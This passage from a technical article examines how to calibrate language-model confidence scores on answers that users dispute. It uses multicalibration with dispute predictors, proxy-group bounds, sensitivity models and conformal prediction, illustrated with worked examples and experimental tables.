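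Telling the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew reduced the effect of correctness from 41 points to 31. Adding examples of real replies did not make it respond to contradiction as people do. As simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were about as sensitive to contradiction as real users, but they pushed back far too often, up to 50% of the time after a contradiction. They also objected more when the assistant was judged wrong.

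Because of these errors, a dispute predictor trained on simulated replies would learn to recognise wrong answers rather than answers that annoy people. The main simulator would also give too high an estimate of the dispute ratio, at 2.3 to 3.6.

### What a justified objection adds

Users' feedback can help models correct errors even when disputes are only weakly linked to errors. In the experiment described at the start, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that real complaints raised the share of problems that models could fix. They also ran a controlled version with 500 difficult questions, mainly about code, maths and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3. A model inserted four kinds of error into the answers, such as swapping cause and effect or omitting a crucial detail. Two models then revised the 2,000 damaged answers, with or without feedback. In a smaller sample, the researchers varied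 how much the feedback revealed. The table shows the share of inserted errors that each model repaired.

| What the model learns from the feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Learning only that something was wrong helped a little, and an explanation helped much more. The variable C records only whether the user objected, so its covariance with correctness leaves out most of the information in a good objection. Every complaint in this experiment was justified, because the model that inserted the error also wrote the complaint. The experiment therefore measures how much a true objection helps, but not how often objections from real users are true.

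Many real complaints aren't about whether the answer is true. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback from real conversations would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% as applying to anyone and the rest as personal, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. An example of personal feedback is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The original recipe wasn't wrong, so counting such replies as disputes will weaken the measured connection between disputes and correctness.

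The same experiments show a weakness in using models to judge correctness. The researchers took the real cases in which only the revision made with the user's feedback solved the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare it with the revision made without feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the successful revision in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. In a cleaner test on the inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the problem without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback.

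Models judge answers least reliably when users know something the models don't. If a model marks a wrong answer as correct and the user rightly objects, the dispute is recorded as an objection to a correct answer. Studies that rely on model judges, including Huang's, may therefore underestimate how informative disputes are. Checking that two models agree doesn't remove the problem if both lack the same knowledge.

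Questions with answer keys avoid this difficulty. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had paid participants answer multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral scenarios in conversation with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations on 396 questions, along with the accuracy of people and models working alone. Researchers could use it to count how often people challenge right and wrong answers of similar difficulty. Chang and colleagues report that participants sometimes recognised mistakes in the model's reasoning. Alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but the gap shrank to between 5 and 9 points when people used the models.

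Such data also have limits. The participants were answering assigned questions for a bonus of ten cents each, and presumably seldom had private information that could contradict the model, such as the official notice in the earlier deadline example. The errors they could catch also depended on what they knew. In the pilots, most participants found the college-level maths questions too hard and tended to accept the model's first answer without much discussion.

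## Calibrating on the answers that are likely to be disputed

A dispute predictor can be useful even if it rarely identifies which answers users will dispute. Because a group in multicalibration can be a weight, a developer can use the predicted probability of a dispute as a group.

### The procedure

The developer works with two datasets, logged conversations and graded answers.

1. Label each user reply in the logs as a dispute or not, and fit a predictor π̂(X) of that label from the question, the answer and the history. The hat marks an estimate of the true dispute probability π(X).
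2. Compute the confidence f(X) and the prediction π̂(X) for each graded answer.
3. Add π̂ to the collection of groups, next to the group of all answers and any topic groups. Also add threshold groups, such as "answers with π̂ above 20%".
4. Audit and patch as before. For the weight π̂, the audit computes the average of π̂(X)(Y − f(X)) at each confidence level.

Conversation logs such as WildChat can supply the disputes, and they don't need correctness labels. People or answer keys can supply the grades, and the graded answers don't need user responses. Because the graded answers should resemble the ones users will receive, it is safest to sample them at random from the logs.

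Some errors in the dispute labels do little harm. If a classifier like Biswas and Lin's misses a third of all disputes regardless of X, every predicted probability of a dispute shrinks by a third. A score calibrated with these smaller probabilities as weights is also calibrated with the correct ones, with a tolerance 1.5 times as large. Selective errors are worse, because a classifier that overlooks polite objections, for example, gives too little weight to the questions that polite people ask.

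A patch for a weight function moves each score in proportion to its weight. If g is the weight, the patch adds ηg(X) to the scores at one confidence level, where

$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,(Y-f)]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}, \qquad \text{and the squared error falls by } \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[g\,(Y-f)]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}.$$

Each average is over the answers at that level. Ye and Li use the same step size in their boosting procedure. Every patch still reduces the squared error, so the procedure must still end, by the same argument.

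In the earlier example with two question types, suppose the predictor has learned that users dispute 5% of type A answers and 15% of type B answers. The weighted average residual is −0.005 and the average squared weight is 0.0125, so η is −0.4. The patch lowers predictions for type A by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points and for type B by 0.4 × 15 = 6 points.

| Average confidence | Type A | Type B | All answers | Disputed answers |
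|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After the patch for π̂ | 78% | 74% | 76% | 75% |
| After patches for all answers at each new level | 90% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Share actually right | 90% | 70% | 80% | 75% |

The patch for π̂ fixes the average confidence on disputed answers but makes the average confidence on type A and overall less accurate. It also gives the two types different confidence levels. The group of all answers then has a gap at each level, and two more patches correct both types. The developer doesn't have to name the types because the dispute predictor already distinguishes them.

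Threshold groups still work when a predictor ranks answers well but gets the probabilities wrong. For example, a developer who trains on equal numbers of disputed and undisputed answers will get predictions that are far too high, but the tenth of answers with the highest π̂ is the same whatever the scale. The weight π̂(X) is the average, over all thresholds t between 0 and 1, of a function that equals 1 when π̂(X) exceeds t and 0 otherwise. So a score with no error on any threshold group at some confidence level also has none under the weight π̂ at that level. The reverse does not hold, because under a single weight, errors on answers likely to be disputed can cancel errors on the others.

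### The guarantee and its condition

The identity for the calibration gap on disputed answers splits further when the developer has only the estimate π̂:

$$P(Y=1 \mid f=v,\,C=1) - v = \frac{\overbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat\pi\,(Y-f) \mid f=v]}^{\text{audited error}} + \overbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\pi-\hat\pi)(p-f) \mid f=v]}^{\text{prediction error}} + \overbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(C,Y \mid X) \mid f=v]}^{\text{outcome information}}}{P(C=1 \mid f=v)}$$

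The score error is the sum of the audited error and the prediction error. Patching keeps the audited error within the tolerance α. The prediction error is zero if π̂ equals π, and the outcome information is zero if disputes are independent of correctness given X. If both conditions hold, the gap on disputed answers is at most α divided by the share of answers that users dispute. As with any small group, the bound gets looser as that share shrinks. If users dispute a tenth of answers, guaranteeing a gap of at most 2 percentage points requires a tolerance of 0.002.

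The prediction error is an average of products, so it can be small even if one factor is not. It is at most the typical (root-mean-square) error of π̂ times the typical remaining error of the score. In the two-type example, a useless predictor that returns 10% for every answer is off by 5 points on each type, and the flat 80% score is off by 10. Multiplying these errors and dividing by the 10% dispute rate gives 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.10 = 0.05, or 5 points, which is the whole original gap. If topic groups had already brought the score within 2 points of p(X), the same predictor would leave a gap of at most 1 point.

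A developer with a poor dispute predictor can therefore still reduce this error by adding ordinary groups, such as topics or features of the model's reasoning. But p(X) is unobservable, so the developer can't calculate exactly how much prediction error remains.

### Disputes as a change of population

Statisticians face a version of this problem when their data come from one population and their question concerns another. For example, a hospital study may have complete data on its own patients, while health officials want to know the death rate in the whole country. The standard remedy is propensity score reweighting, in which an analyst estimates how much more common each kind of person is in the target population than in the source, and weights the study's patients accordingly. The analyst must make a new estimate for each target population.

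Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed in *Universal adaptability* that one multicalibrated predictor can replace all of these estimates. The predictor is multicalibrated over a collection of weight functions that could turn the source population into a plausible target. The analyst then averages its predictions over people in the target, without needing to know their outcomes. The error is at most that of the best reweighting in the collection, plus the tolerance, plus a term for how far that reweighting is from the true one. *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies the idea to estimates of treatment effects and contrasts it with the usual methods, which assume that the analyst knows the shift at the time of estimation.

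For chatbot answers, the source is all answers and the target is the disputed ones. Weighting the source by π(X)/P(C = 1) gives the target's distribution of X. Kim and colleagues assume that the relation between X and the outcome is the same in both populations, which is called ignorability. Here, this means that a dispute carries no information about correctness beyond X, so the outcome information is zero. Under that assumption, a developer could estimate the accuracy of disputed answers by averaging their confidence scores, without grading any of them.

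The theorem of Kim and colleagues requires only multiaccuracy, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and so does the version in *HappyMap* (2023). Both results therefore concern only the average confidence on disputed answers. Calibration at every confidence level requires full multicalibration.

Recalibrating on graded answers reweighted by the dispute predictor π̂ would fit the score to the disputed answers but leave it less well calibrated on the rest. Multicalibration produces a single score that is calibrated on both, and it can cover several kinds of users. The features that attract disputes differ between products, so a developer can add one dispute predictor per product, or a range of plausible predictors for a product that has no users yet.

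Kim and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys with about 20,000 people each. Older people were overrepresented in the source survey, so its 15-year death rate was 27.7%, compared with 17.6% in the target. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true rate in the target survey.

| Method | Everyone | Ages 18–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Source average, unadjusted | 10.1 points | 1.6 points |
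| Reweighting | 2.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Random forest | 1.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Random forest, multicalibrated | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |

Multicalibration improved the random forest in both columns, but it did not beat reweighting everywhere. Its results also depended on the collection of groups. In a separate voting experiment, Kim and colleagues exaggerated the difference between an online survey and a high-quality one. When that difference followed a logistic formula, a predictor audited with ridge regression, a linear method, stayed accurate, but one audited with decision trees had considerable error. The tree-based audit worked well when the difference followed a decision tree.

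Ye and Li's bound on the error in the target grows with the distance between the true weight and the closest function in the calibrated class. For disputes, the true weight is π(X) divided by the share of answers disputed, so when users dispute a tenth of answers, any error in π̂ is multiplied by ten. The theorem also assumes that the relation between X and the outcome stays fixed, so it does not cover users who dispute answers because of information that X leaves out.

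In Ye and Li's simulations, tree-based audits reduced bias and squared error much more than linear audits or constant corrections did on nonlinear subgroups and on shifts that nobody had specified in advance. Ye and Li suggest building the expected shift into the collection when it is known, and using trees as a safer default otherwise, though trees can also fail, as they did in the voting experiment. For disputes, a developer can do both, adding π̂ as the best guess and trees for whatever it misses. In the simulations, no method, including trees, noticeably reduced the groups' bias when the audit had neither the group labels nor the variables that defined them. If users dispute answers for reasons that are not reflected in X, a richer collection of groups will not help.

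### A bound that allows for informed users

Another result drops the assumption about users. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) studies fairness when group labels are missing, for example because privacy rules keep patients' race out of the data. One dataset contains features and outcomes, and another contains features and group membership. A proxy ĝ(X), built from the second dataset, gives a yes-or-no prediction of membership. The developer of a dispute predictor has the same two kinds of data.

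Let err be the share of answers for which the proxy and the user's actual reaction differ, and let MSE be the average squared error of the confidence scores. The lemma, written for disputes, is

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[C(Y-f)]\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[\hat g(Y-f)]\bigr| + \min\!\left(\text{err},\ \sqrt{\text{MSE}\cdot\text{err}}\right).$$

The same bound holds for calibration error, which adds up the gaps over all confidence levels. The proof has three steps.

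1. Write C as ĝ + (C − ĝ). The error on disputed answers is then the error on the proxy group plus the average of (C − ĝ)(Y − f).
2. The difference C − ĝ is zero wherever the proxy is right, and it is 1 or −1 on the remaining share, err. A residual is never larger than 1, so the average is at most err.
3. Alternatively, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Those averages are err and MSE.

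These steps don't depend on why a user disputes an answer, so the lemma covers users who object at random, users who object to answers on a particular topic, and users who know every answer and object only to the wrong ones. The lemma can be this general because it assumes the worst case for every answer on which the proxy is wrong.

The bound rules out no possible calibration gap among disputed answers when users dispute 10% of the answers, the MSE is 0.16, and the proxy never predicts a dispute. A model has this MSE if it is right on 80% of its answers and always claims 80%. The proxy group is empty, so it contributes no error. The proxy is wrong on exactly the disputed answers, so err is 0.10. The square root of 0.16 × 0.10 is 0.126, so the minimum is 0.10. Dividing by the share of disputed answers, 0.10, gives a bound of 1, or 100 points, and no calibration gap can exceed 100 points.

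A proxy that is wrong on 4% of answers does better. The smaller of 0.04 and 0.08 is 0.04, so the proxy's mistakes add at most 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4, or 40 points, to whatever error remains on the proxy group. The added error can be a large part of those 40 points. Suppose the proxy flags 60 of 1,000 answers and 48 of them are right, so the 80% score is exactly calibrated on them. If users dispute those 60 and another 40 that are all wrong, only 48 of the 100 disputed answers are right, which is 32 points below the stated confidence.

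The next table shows the most, in points, that a proxy's mistakes can add when users dispute 10% of the answers. An MSE of 0.02 corresponds to a model that is right on 98% of its answers and gives each one a confidence of 98%.

| Share of answers on which the proxy is wrong | MSE 0.16 | MSE 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (never predicts a dispute) | 100 | 45 |
| 4% | 40 | 28 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 |

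Current dispute predictors are unlikely to get past the first row. Flagging a set of answers lowers the proxy's error only if users dispute more than half of them. In Biswas and Lin's data, users disputed only 34.6% even of the answers given right after a challenge. For 1,000 such answers, flagging all of them produces 654 errors and flagging none produces 346. Using a probability as the proxy does not help. If π̂ is 10% for every answer, the same argument gives a bound of 120 points.

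Bharti and colleagues had much better proxies, because features in the data often reveal race and sex. Their proxy for sex on chest X-rays was wrong for 2.7% of patients. They used the lemma to compute an upper bound on the calibration error across all the true groups, then multicalibrated a decision tree over the proxies. The bound fell from 0.21 to 0.13 for predictions of income, from 0.25 to 0.09 for public health insurance and from 0.42 to 0.13 for a lung condition on chest X-rays. These figures are averages over the whole population, so the error inside a small group could be several times larger.

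Patching can lower a model's error on the proxy groups and its MSE, but not the proxy's error rate. Two other models for the chest X-rays already had errors of about 0.03 on the proxy groups, and further patching hardly changed their certified maximum of 0.11 to 0.12. Most of that came from the proxies, the worst of which was wrong for 9.2% of patients. Likewise, once the scores are calibrated on the predicted disputes, only a better predictor of disputes would tighten the bound.

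### What a weak dispute predictor can repair

The lemma's bound is a worst case, and the true gap can be zero even when the bound is 100 points. In the two-type example, the best possible predictor has an AUC of only 0.64, about the same as the figures for real conversations in the previous section. No yes-or-no proxy built from the types does better than one that never predicts a dispute, so the lemma allows a gap of any size. But multicalibrating with the best predictor removes the gap entirely.

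The predictor's AUC therefore doesn't show how well the procedure will work. It can be low because the predictor overlooks features that matter, which leaves prediction error, or because users dispute answers erratically, in which case the predictor may already be as good as possible.

How much a predictor can repair depends on how much two quantities vary among answers with the same confidence, namely the dispute probability and the true accuracy. For a score that is calibrated overall, the part of the gap that comes from score error is

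$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, p \mid f=v)}{\mathbb{E}[\pi \mid f=v]} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{SD}(\pi)}{\mathbb{E}[\pi]} \times \mathrm{SD}(p) \quad \text{in absolute value,}$$

where SD is the standard deviation among answers at that level. In the two-type example, this is (0.05 / 0.10) × 0.10, or 5 points. For real conversations, Biswas and Lin's rates give a rough idea of the first factor. If the only available feature is the user's previous reply, the dispute probability averages about 14% with a standard deviation of about 9 points, a ratio of about 0.6. If accuracy varied by 10 points among answers with equal confidence, a predictor based on that feature could repair at most about 6 points. It would repair that much only if accuracy fell exactly in step with the rising chance of a dispute. Nobody has measured that relationship on real conversations.

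No dispute predictor based on X can supply information about correctness that X lacks. In the example of 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, only 40 of the 100 disputed answers were right and nothing in X distinguished the answers, so the best predictor gives every answer a 10% chance of being disputed. Calibration with equal weights is ordinary calibration, which the model already has, so the audit finds no error and leaves the confidence at 80%.

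The audit can't detect this problem because it uses separate datasets for disputes and grades, which is also what makes the data cheap to collect. The logs record which answers users disputed but not which were right, and the graded answers record the reverse. Together, they determine π and p, and therefore the score error, but not how often disputes and errors coincide among answers that look alike. In this example, both datasets would look the same whether all 100 disputed answers were wrong or all 100 were right. To narrow the range of possibilities, a developer needs answers that have both a user's reaction and a grade.

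## What can still be guaranteed when disputes cannot be predicted

Suppose a developer has calibrated a model's confidence overall and knows from conversation logs how often users dispute its answers, but has no useful way to predict disputes and no graded answers that users also reacted to. Overall calibration and the dispute rate still limit how inaccurate the disputed answers can be, because the number of wrong answers among them can't exceed the total number of wrong answers the model gives.

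### The worst-case range

Take all the answers with confidence v, and let r be the share of them that users dispute. Let a be the accuracy of the disputed answers and b the accuracy of the rest. Since the score is calibrated, the two average out to v:

$$r\,a + (1-r)\,b = v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{v - (1-r)\,b}{r}.$$

Nobody knows b, but it lies between 0 and 1. If b is 1, every error is among the disputed answers and a is as low as it can be. If b is 0, a is as high as it can be. Since a also lies between 0 and 1,

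$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{v-1+r}{r}\right) \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{v}{r}\right).$$

Counting answers gives the same result. The table takes 1,000 answers at each confidence level, of which users dispute 100.

| Confidence | Wrong answers | Fewest disputed answers that can be right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 90 of 100 |
| 95% | 50 | 50 of 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 80% | 200 | 0 of 100 |

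The lower limit on the accuracy of disputed answers is above zero only when users dispute more answers than the model gets wrong. The upper limit matters for answers with very low confidence. For example, if users dispute a tenth of the answers given at 5% confidence, at most half of the disputed answers are right.

Every value in the range is possible for some group of users, so narrowing it requires more informative scores, not just further analysis of v and r. In the earlier example of state capitals (99% right) and theorem citations (61% right), suppose there are 1,000 answers of each kind and users dispute a tenth of each. With the pooled score of 80%, all the disputed answers could be wrong. If the developer multicalibrates over the two topics, the score for capitals rises to 99%, and at least 90 of the 100 disputed capitals must be right. All the disputed citations could still be wrong,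 but at least 45% of the disputed answers overall must now be right. In general, the share of answers that are both disputed and wrong is at most the average of min(π(X), 1 − p(X)), which never rises as the features become more detailed.

The range also gives a tighter bound than the proxy-group lemma when there is no dispute predictor. At 98% confidence, with a tenth of the answers disputed, the lemma allows a gap of up to 45 points, while the range allows at most 18 because it uses the score's calibration at that confidence level.

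Small calibration errors matter a lot because the calculation divides them by r. If answers with 95% confidence are right only 94% of the time, the lower limit falls from 50% to 40%. A classifier that misses disputes makes r too small, which only widens the range, but one that counts harmless replies as disputes is more dangerous because it makes the lower limit too high.

### Bounds instead of estimates

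When data can't settle on one value, econometricians have long reported every value consistent with the data. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) does this for treatments, where nobody observes how treated people would have fared without the treatment. The problem of disputed answers is closer to the one in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995), which shows that a population's average can still be bounded when the data mix cases from that population with erroneous ones. Here, the answers at one confidence level mix disputed and undisputed ones, and the developer knows the overall average and the proportions of the mixture.

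A range from 0% to 100% is correct but useless, and narrowing it requires an assumption. Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that inference always requires assumptions about the population and how it was sampled. In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher varies the strength of an added assumption and reports how the conclusion changes.

### Capping the dispute ratio

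For disputes, a natural assumption is a cap on the dispute ratio. Among answers with confidence v, let d₁ be the share of right answers that users dispute and d₀ the share of wrong ones. The accuracy of the disputed answers is then

$$a = \frac{v\,d_1}{v\,d_1 + (1-v)\,d_0} = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,(d_0/d_1)}.$$

If the ratio d₀/d₁ is at most L, then

$$a \;\ge\; \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,L}.$$

The result no longer depends on the disputed share r. A confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is right, and a dispute divides those odds by the dispute ratio. With a ratio of 6, as in the first example of 1,000 answers, the odds fall to 4 to 6, or a 40% chance that the answer is right.

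The table shows the lowest possible accuracy of disputed answers for several caps. The last column is for no cap, when users dispute a tenth of the answers.

| Confidence | L = 1.2 | L = 1.9 | L = 6 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 94% | 91% | 76% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% | 68% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 56% | 44% | 20% | 0% |

When users dispute many answers, the worst-case range can be tighter than the range from a cap on the ratio. If they dispute 30% of the answers given with 95% confidence, at least 83% of the disputed answers must be right whatever the ratio is, while capping the ratio at 6 guarantees only 76%. Both lower limits hold, so the developer can use the higher one.

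The formula also shows how informative disputes would have to be to overturn a conclusion. A disputed answer is still more likely right than wrong as long as the ratio is below v/(1 − v). This threshold is 19 at 95% confidence, 4 at 80% and 1.5 at 60%.

If users never dispute right answers more often than wrong ones, the accuracy of disputed answers also has an upper limit of v. Popular misconceptions can break that assumption. If users dispute right answers up to L times as often as wrong ones, the upper limit is vL/(vL + 1 − v), which is 88% for L = 1.9 at 80% confidence.

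### What the data on real users support

The only available ratios for real users come from Huang's data. The next table adds rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published intervals and sample sizes. It also gives the accuracy of disputed answers if the ratio is at the top of its interval.

| Situation | Dispute ratio | Rough interval | Accuracy at 80% confidence, using the top of the interval |
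|---|---|---|---|
| After a contradiction | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.7 | 70% |
| After an endorsement | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.7 | 60% |
| After a contradiction, second judge | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 | 51% |

These ratios are estimates, but L has to be a maximum, so a developer who sets L to 1.9 because one small sample gave that number is guessing. A cap of 4 would cover all three intervals, but it guarantees only 50% accuracy on answers given with 80% confidence.

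Huang's ratios have bigger problems than sampling error. The formula needs the ratio at one confidence level, but Huang's ratios pool all levels. Pooling can make uninformative disputes look informative, as shown earlier, but it can also do the reverse. In the two-type example where the flat 80% score was calibrated on the disputed answers, the pooled ratio is exactly 1, although the ratios within the types are 1.4 and 2. Labelling errors probably also pull the measured ratios towards 1. The users had all stated a position beforehand, so the data contain little evidence about someone who asks a factual question and doubts the reply.

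The definition of a dispute seems to matter less. When Huang also counted replies saying that the assistant misread the request ("I meant ..."), the ratios were 1.3 after a contradiction and 1.7 after an endorsement. The classifier that labelled the replies found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public test set, but the ratio stays the same if the classifier misses objections to right and wrong answers equally often.

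Experiments on AI advice measure something similar under controlled conditions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the hit rate as the probability that a person accepts correct advice and the false alarm rate as the probability that they accept incorrect advice. If every rejection counted as a dispute, the dispute ratio would be (1 − false alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate). The paper measures how well people distinguish correct from incorrect advice using d′, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate after converting each to a z-score (a position on the normal curve).

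The dispute ratio can change while d′ stays the same. Users who dispute 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones have a d′ of about 1.1 and a ratio of 6. If they became readier to object and disputed 20% of right answers, they would dispute about 61% of wrong ones at the same d′, and the ratio would fall to about 3. A ratio measured in one product may therefore not hold in another where users object more freely, even if they are equally good at spotting errors.

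### Tan's marginal sensitivity model

A cap on the dispute ratio closely resembles a method from causal inference, the study of cause and effect. Researchers who compare treated and untreated patients worry about hidden factors that affect both who gets the treatment and who recovers. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly such factors can influence selection. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives a version for yes-or-no outcomes. Written for disputes, it is

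$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\text{odds}(C=1 \mid X, Y)}{\text{odds}(C=1 \mid X)} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

Learning whether an answer is right changes the odds of a dispute by at most a factor of Λ. If Λ is 1, disputes are unrelated to correctness given X, and the outcome information is zero. The hidden factor is whatever the user knows that X doesn't include, such as the official notice in the deadline example. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) points out that the model needs no assumption about how the hidden factor works. A cap on the dispute ratio doesn't need one either.

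L and Λ aren't interchangeable. L compares wrong answers directly with right ones, while Tan's model compares each kind of answer with the average. In the example of 1,000 answers, the dispute ratio is 6. The odds of a dispute are 3 to 7 for wrong answers and 1 to 9 for all answers, so Λ has to be at least about 3.9, the factor by which these odds differ. An older model by Paul Rosenbaum, like L, compares cases with each other. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) shows that a limit of Λ in the marginal model implies a limit of Λ² in Rosenbaum's. For disputes, Λ = 1.4 means that the odds for right and wrong answers with the same X differ by a factor of at most 1.96, so the ratio of their probabilities can't exceed 1.96 either. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) describes a variant by Basit and colleagues that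 is even closer to the dispute ratio because it limits probabilities instead of odds.

Tan's model also applies to answers with the same X, whereas L so far has applied to all answers with the same confidence. Multicalibration connects the two. Suppose the score is calibrated under the weight π, and that for every X the dispute ratio is at most L, with L at least 1. The accuracy of the disputed answers at level v is then at least the π-weighted average of h(p(X)), where h(p) = p/(p + (1 − p)L). Because h is convex, this average is at least h of the π-weighted average of p(X), which calibration under π makes equal to v. This gives the same lower limit as before, v/(v + (1 − v)L). A developer with a good dispute predictor can therefore use it to remove the score error, and then needs a limit only on how much users know beyond X.

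### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. It replaces a single answer and its probability with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. For a multiple-choice question, the set might be B alone when the model gives B a high probability, and A, B and D when the probability is spread among them.

Conformal prediction scores how badly each answer option fits the model's prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. A developer with 99 graded questions computes the score of the right option for each one and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. The set for a new question contains every option that scores at or below the threshold. If the new question is exchangeable with the graded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then the score of its right option is equally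 likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the right option in the set.

Like calibration, this guarantee is an average over all questions. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which prediction sets with a nominal error rate of 1% missed the true outcome for more than 30% of the seemingly promising drugs. The same worst-case argument applies to disputes. If the sets miss the right answer with probability α overall and users dispute a share r of the answers, the miss rate on the disputed ones is at most α/r. If users dispute a tenth of the answers, 99% coverage overall guarantees at least 90% coverage on the disputed ones, whoever the users are. A developer can always get this guarantee by enlarging the sets, but sets that list most of the options are of little use.

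### Coverage on a selected subset

Jin and Ren give a more efficient method for subsets chosen by a known rule. Among the cases the rule selects, the prediction set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. To build the set for a selected new case, the method swaps that case with each graded case in turn and reruns the selection rule. If the rule selects the graded case now in the new case's position, that graded case joins a "reference set". The method computes its threshold from the reference set alone, because those cases remain exchangeable with the new case after selection.

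The rule for selecting cases can be almost anything, provided that it doesn't depend on the order of the graded data. It can pick the 100 cases with the highest predicted risk, every case above a percentile, or the best combination within a budget. It can use the correct outcomes of the graded cases and the features of the new ones, but not the outcomes of the new ones.

Selecting the 100 answers with the highest π̂ is therefore allowed, and the reference set consists of the graded answers whose π̂ is above the same cutoff. The guarantee applies to the answers that the program expects users to dispute, which may differ greatly from those they actually dispute.

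Selecting the answers that users actually disputed isn't allowed if the developer has only the question, the answer and a grade. The procedure has to determine whether the user would have disputed each graded answer, and no rule based on X can do that. Selecting on disputes is allowed if the graded answers come from real conversations, each with a recorded reaction. The reaction is then one more feature, and the reference set consists of the graded answers that users disputed. The method then reduces to Mondrian conformal prediction, an older method that sorts cases into categories and calibrates each separately.

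Only nine disputed and graded answers are needed to guarantee 90% coverage, but nine is the minimum because with fewer the set has to include everything. With 99, the average coverage is between 90% and 91% if no two scores are tied. These are averages over possible samples of graded answers, so a particular sample of nine could give much lower coverage.

A single confidence score can't be both 40% for the disputed answers and 80% for all answers, but a set can be large enough for both. The developer computes one threshold from all the graded answers and another from the disputed ones, and uses the larger. The resulting set has at least 90% coverage both overall and on the disputed answers, and the system can show it before the user replies. Users who don't object then receive larger sets than they need.

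### Coverage on groups, and claims in long replies

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, provide coverage on many overlapping groups at once, as multicalibration does for confidence. The developer names the groups in advance, and the method fits a threshold that varies with X. Coverage in each group is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)},$$

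where n is the number of graded cases. With 10 groups and 10,000 graded answers, a group that holds a tenth of the cases has between 90% and 91% coverage. A randomized version has exactly 90%.

The method also handles weight functions, so π̂ can be included in the collection. Coverage then holds for a population reweighted by π̂, which matches the disputed answers if π̂ is accurate and disputes carry no information about the outcome. Gibbs and colleagues note that their goal is a form of multiaccuracy, and that exact coverage for every X is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that users of the method have to know in advance which shifts to expect, and reports that the method's sets were significantly larger than optimal in the paper's experiments.

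Sets of answers don't suit long replies. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, instead split a reply into claims and remove the ones that score poorly, with a guaranteed probability that no false claim remains. In their example, a GPT-3.5-Turbo reply about how often people need a shingles vaccine loses nearly all its text under a 90% guarantee but keeps almost all of it when the guarantee is lowered to 63%.

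They therefore let the probability that a reply contains no false claims vary between replies, so that most replies keep at least 70% of their claims, and they calibrate the probabilities they report. Among similar prompts, such as questions about one medical area, replies with a stated probability of 70% to 80% are free of false claims 70% to 80% of the time. They note that this guarantee closely resembles multicalibration. The one formal difference is that their guarantee averages over possible calibration samples as well as new prompts, while multicalibration concerns the predictor built from the sample at hand.

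The groups depend on the prompt, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the replies that users dispute. In the main experiment, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. If users dispute a tenth of the replies, the worst-case range guarantees nothing, even at 85%. With a dispute ratio of at most 1.9, at least 75% of the disputed replies with a stated probability of 85% would be free of false claims.

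### The guarantees ranked by what they assume

The table runs from the weakest assumption about users to the strongest. Every row also assumes that new answers resemble the graded ones. The second row needs more data than the first, but the developer can meet its condition by sampling conversations properly. Without such data, nobody can test the assumptions in the last two rows.

| Assumption about users | Guarantee for disputed answers | With 80% confidence and 10% disputed |
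|---|---|---|
| None, but the disputed share r is known | Accuracy within the worst-case range; sets miss at most α/r | No lower limit on accuracy |
| New users react like those in a graded sample of conversations | Sets with a chosen coverage | 90% coverage, with larger sets |
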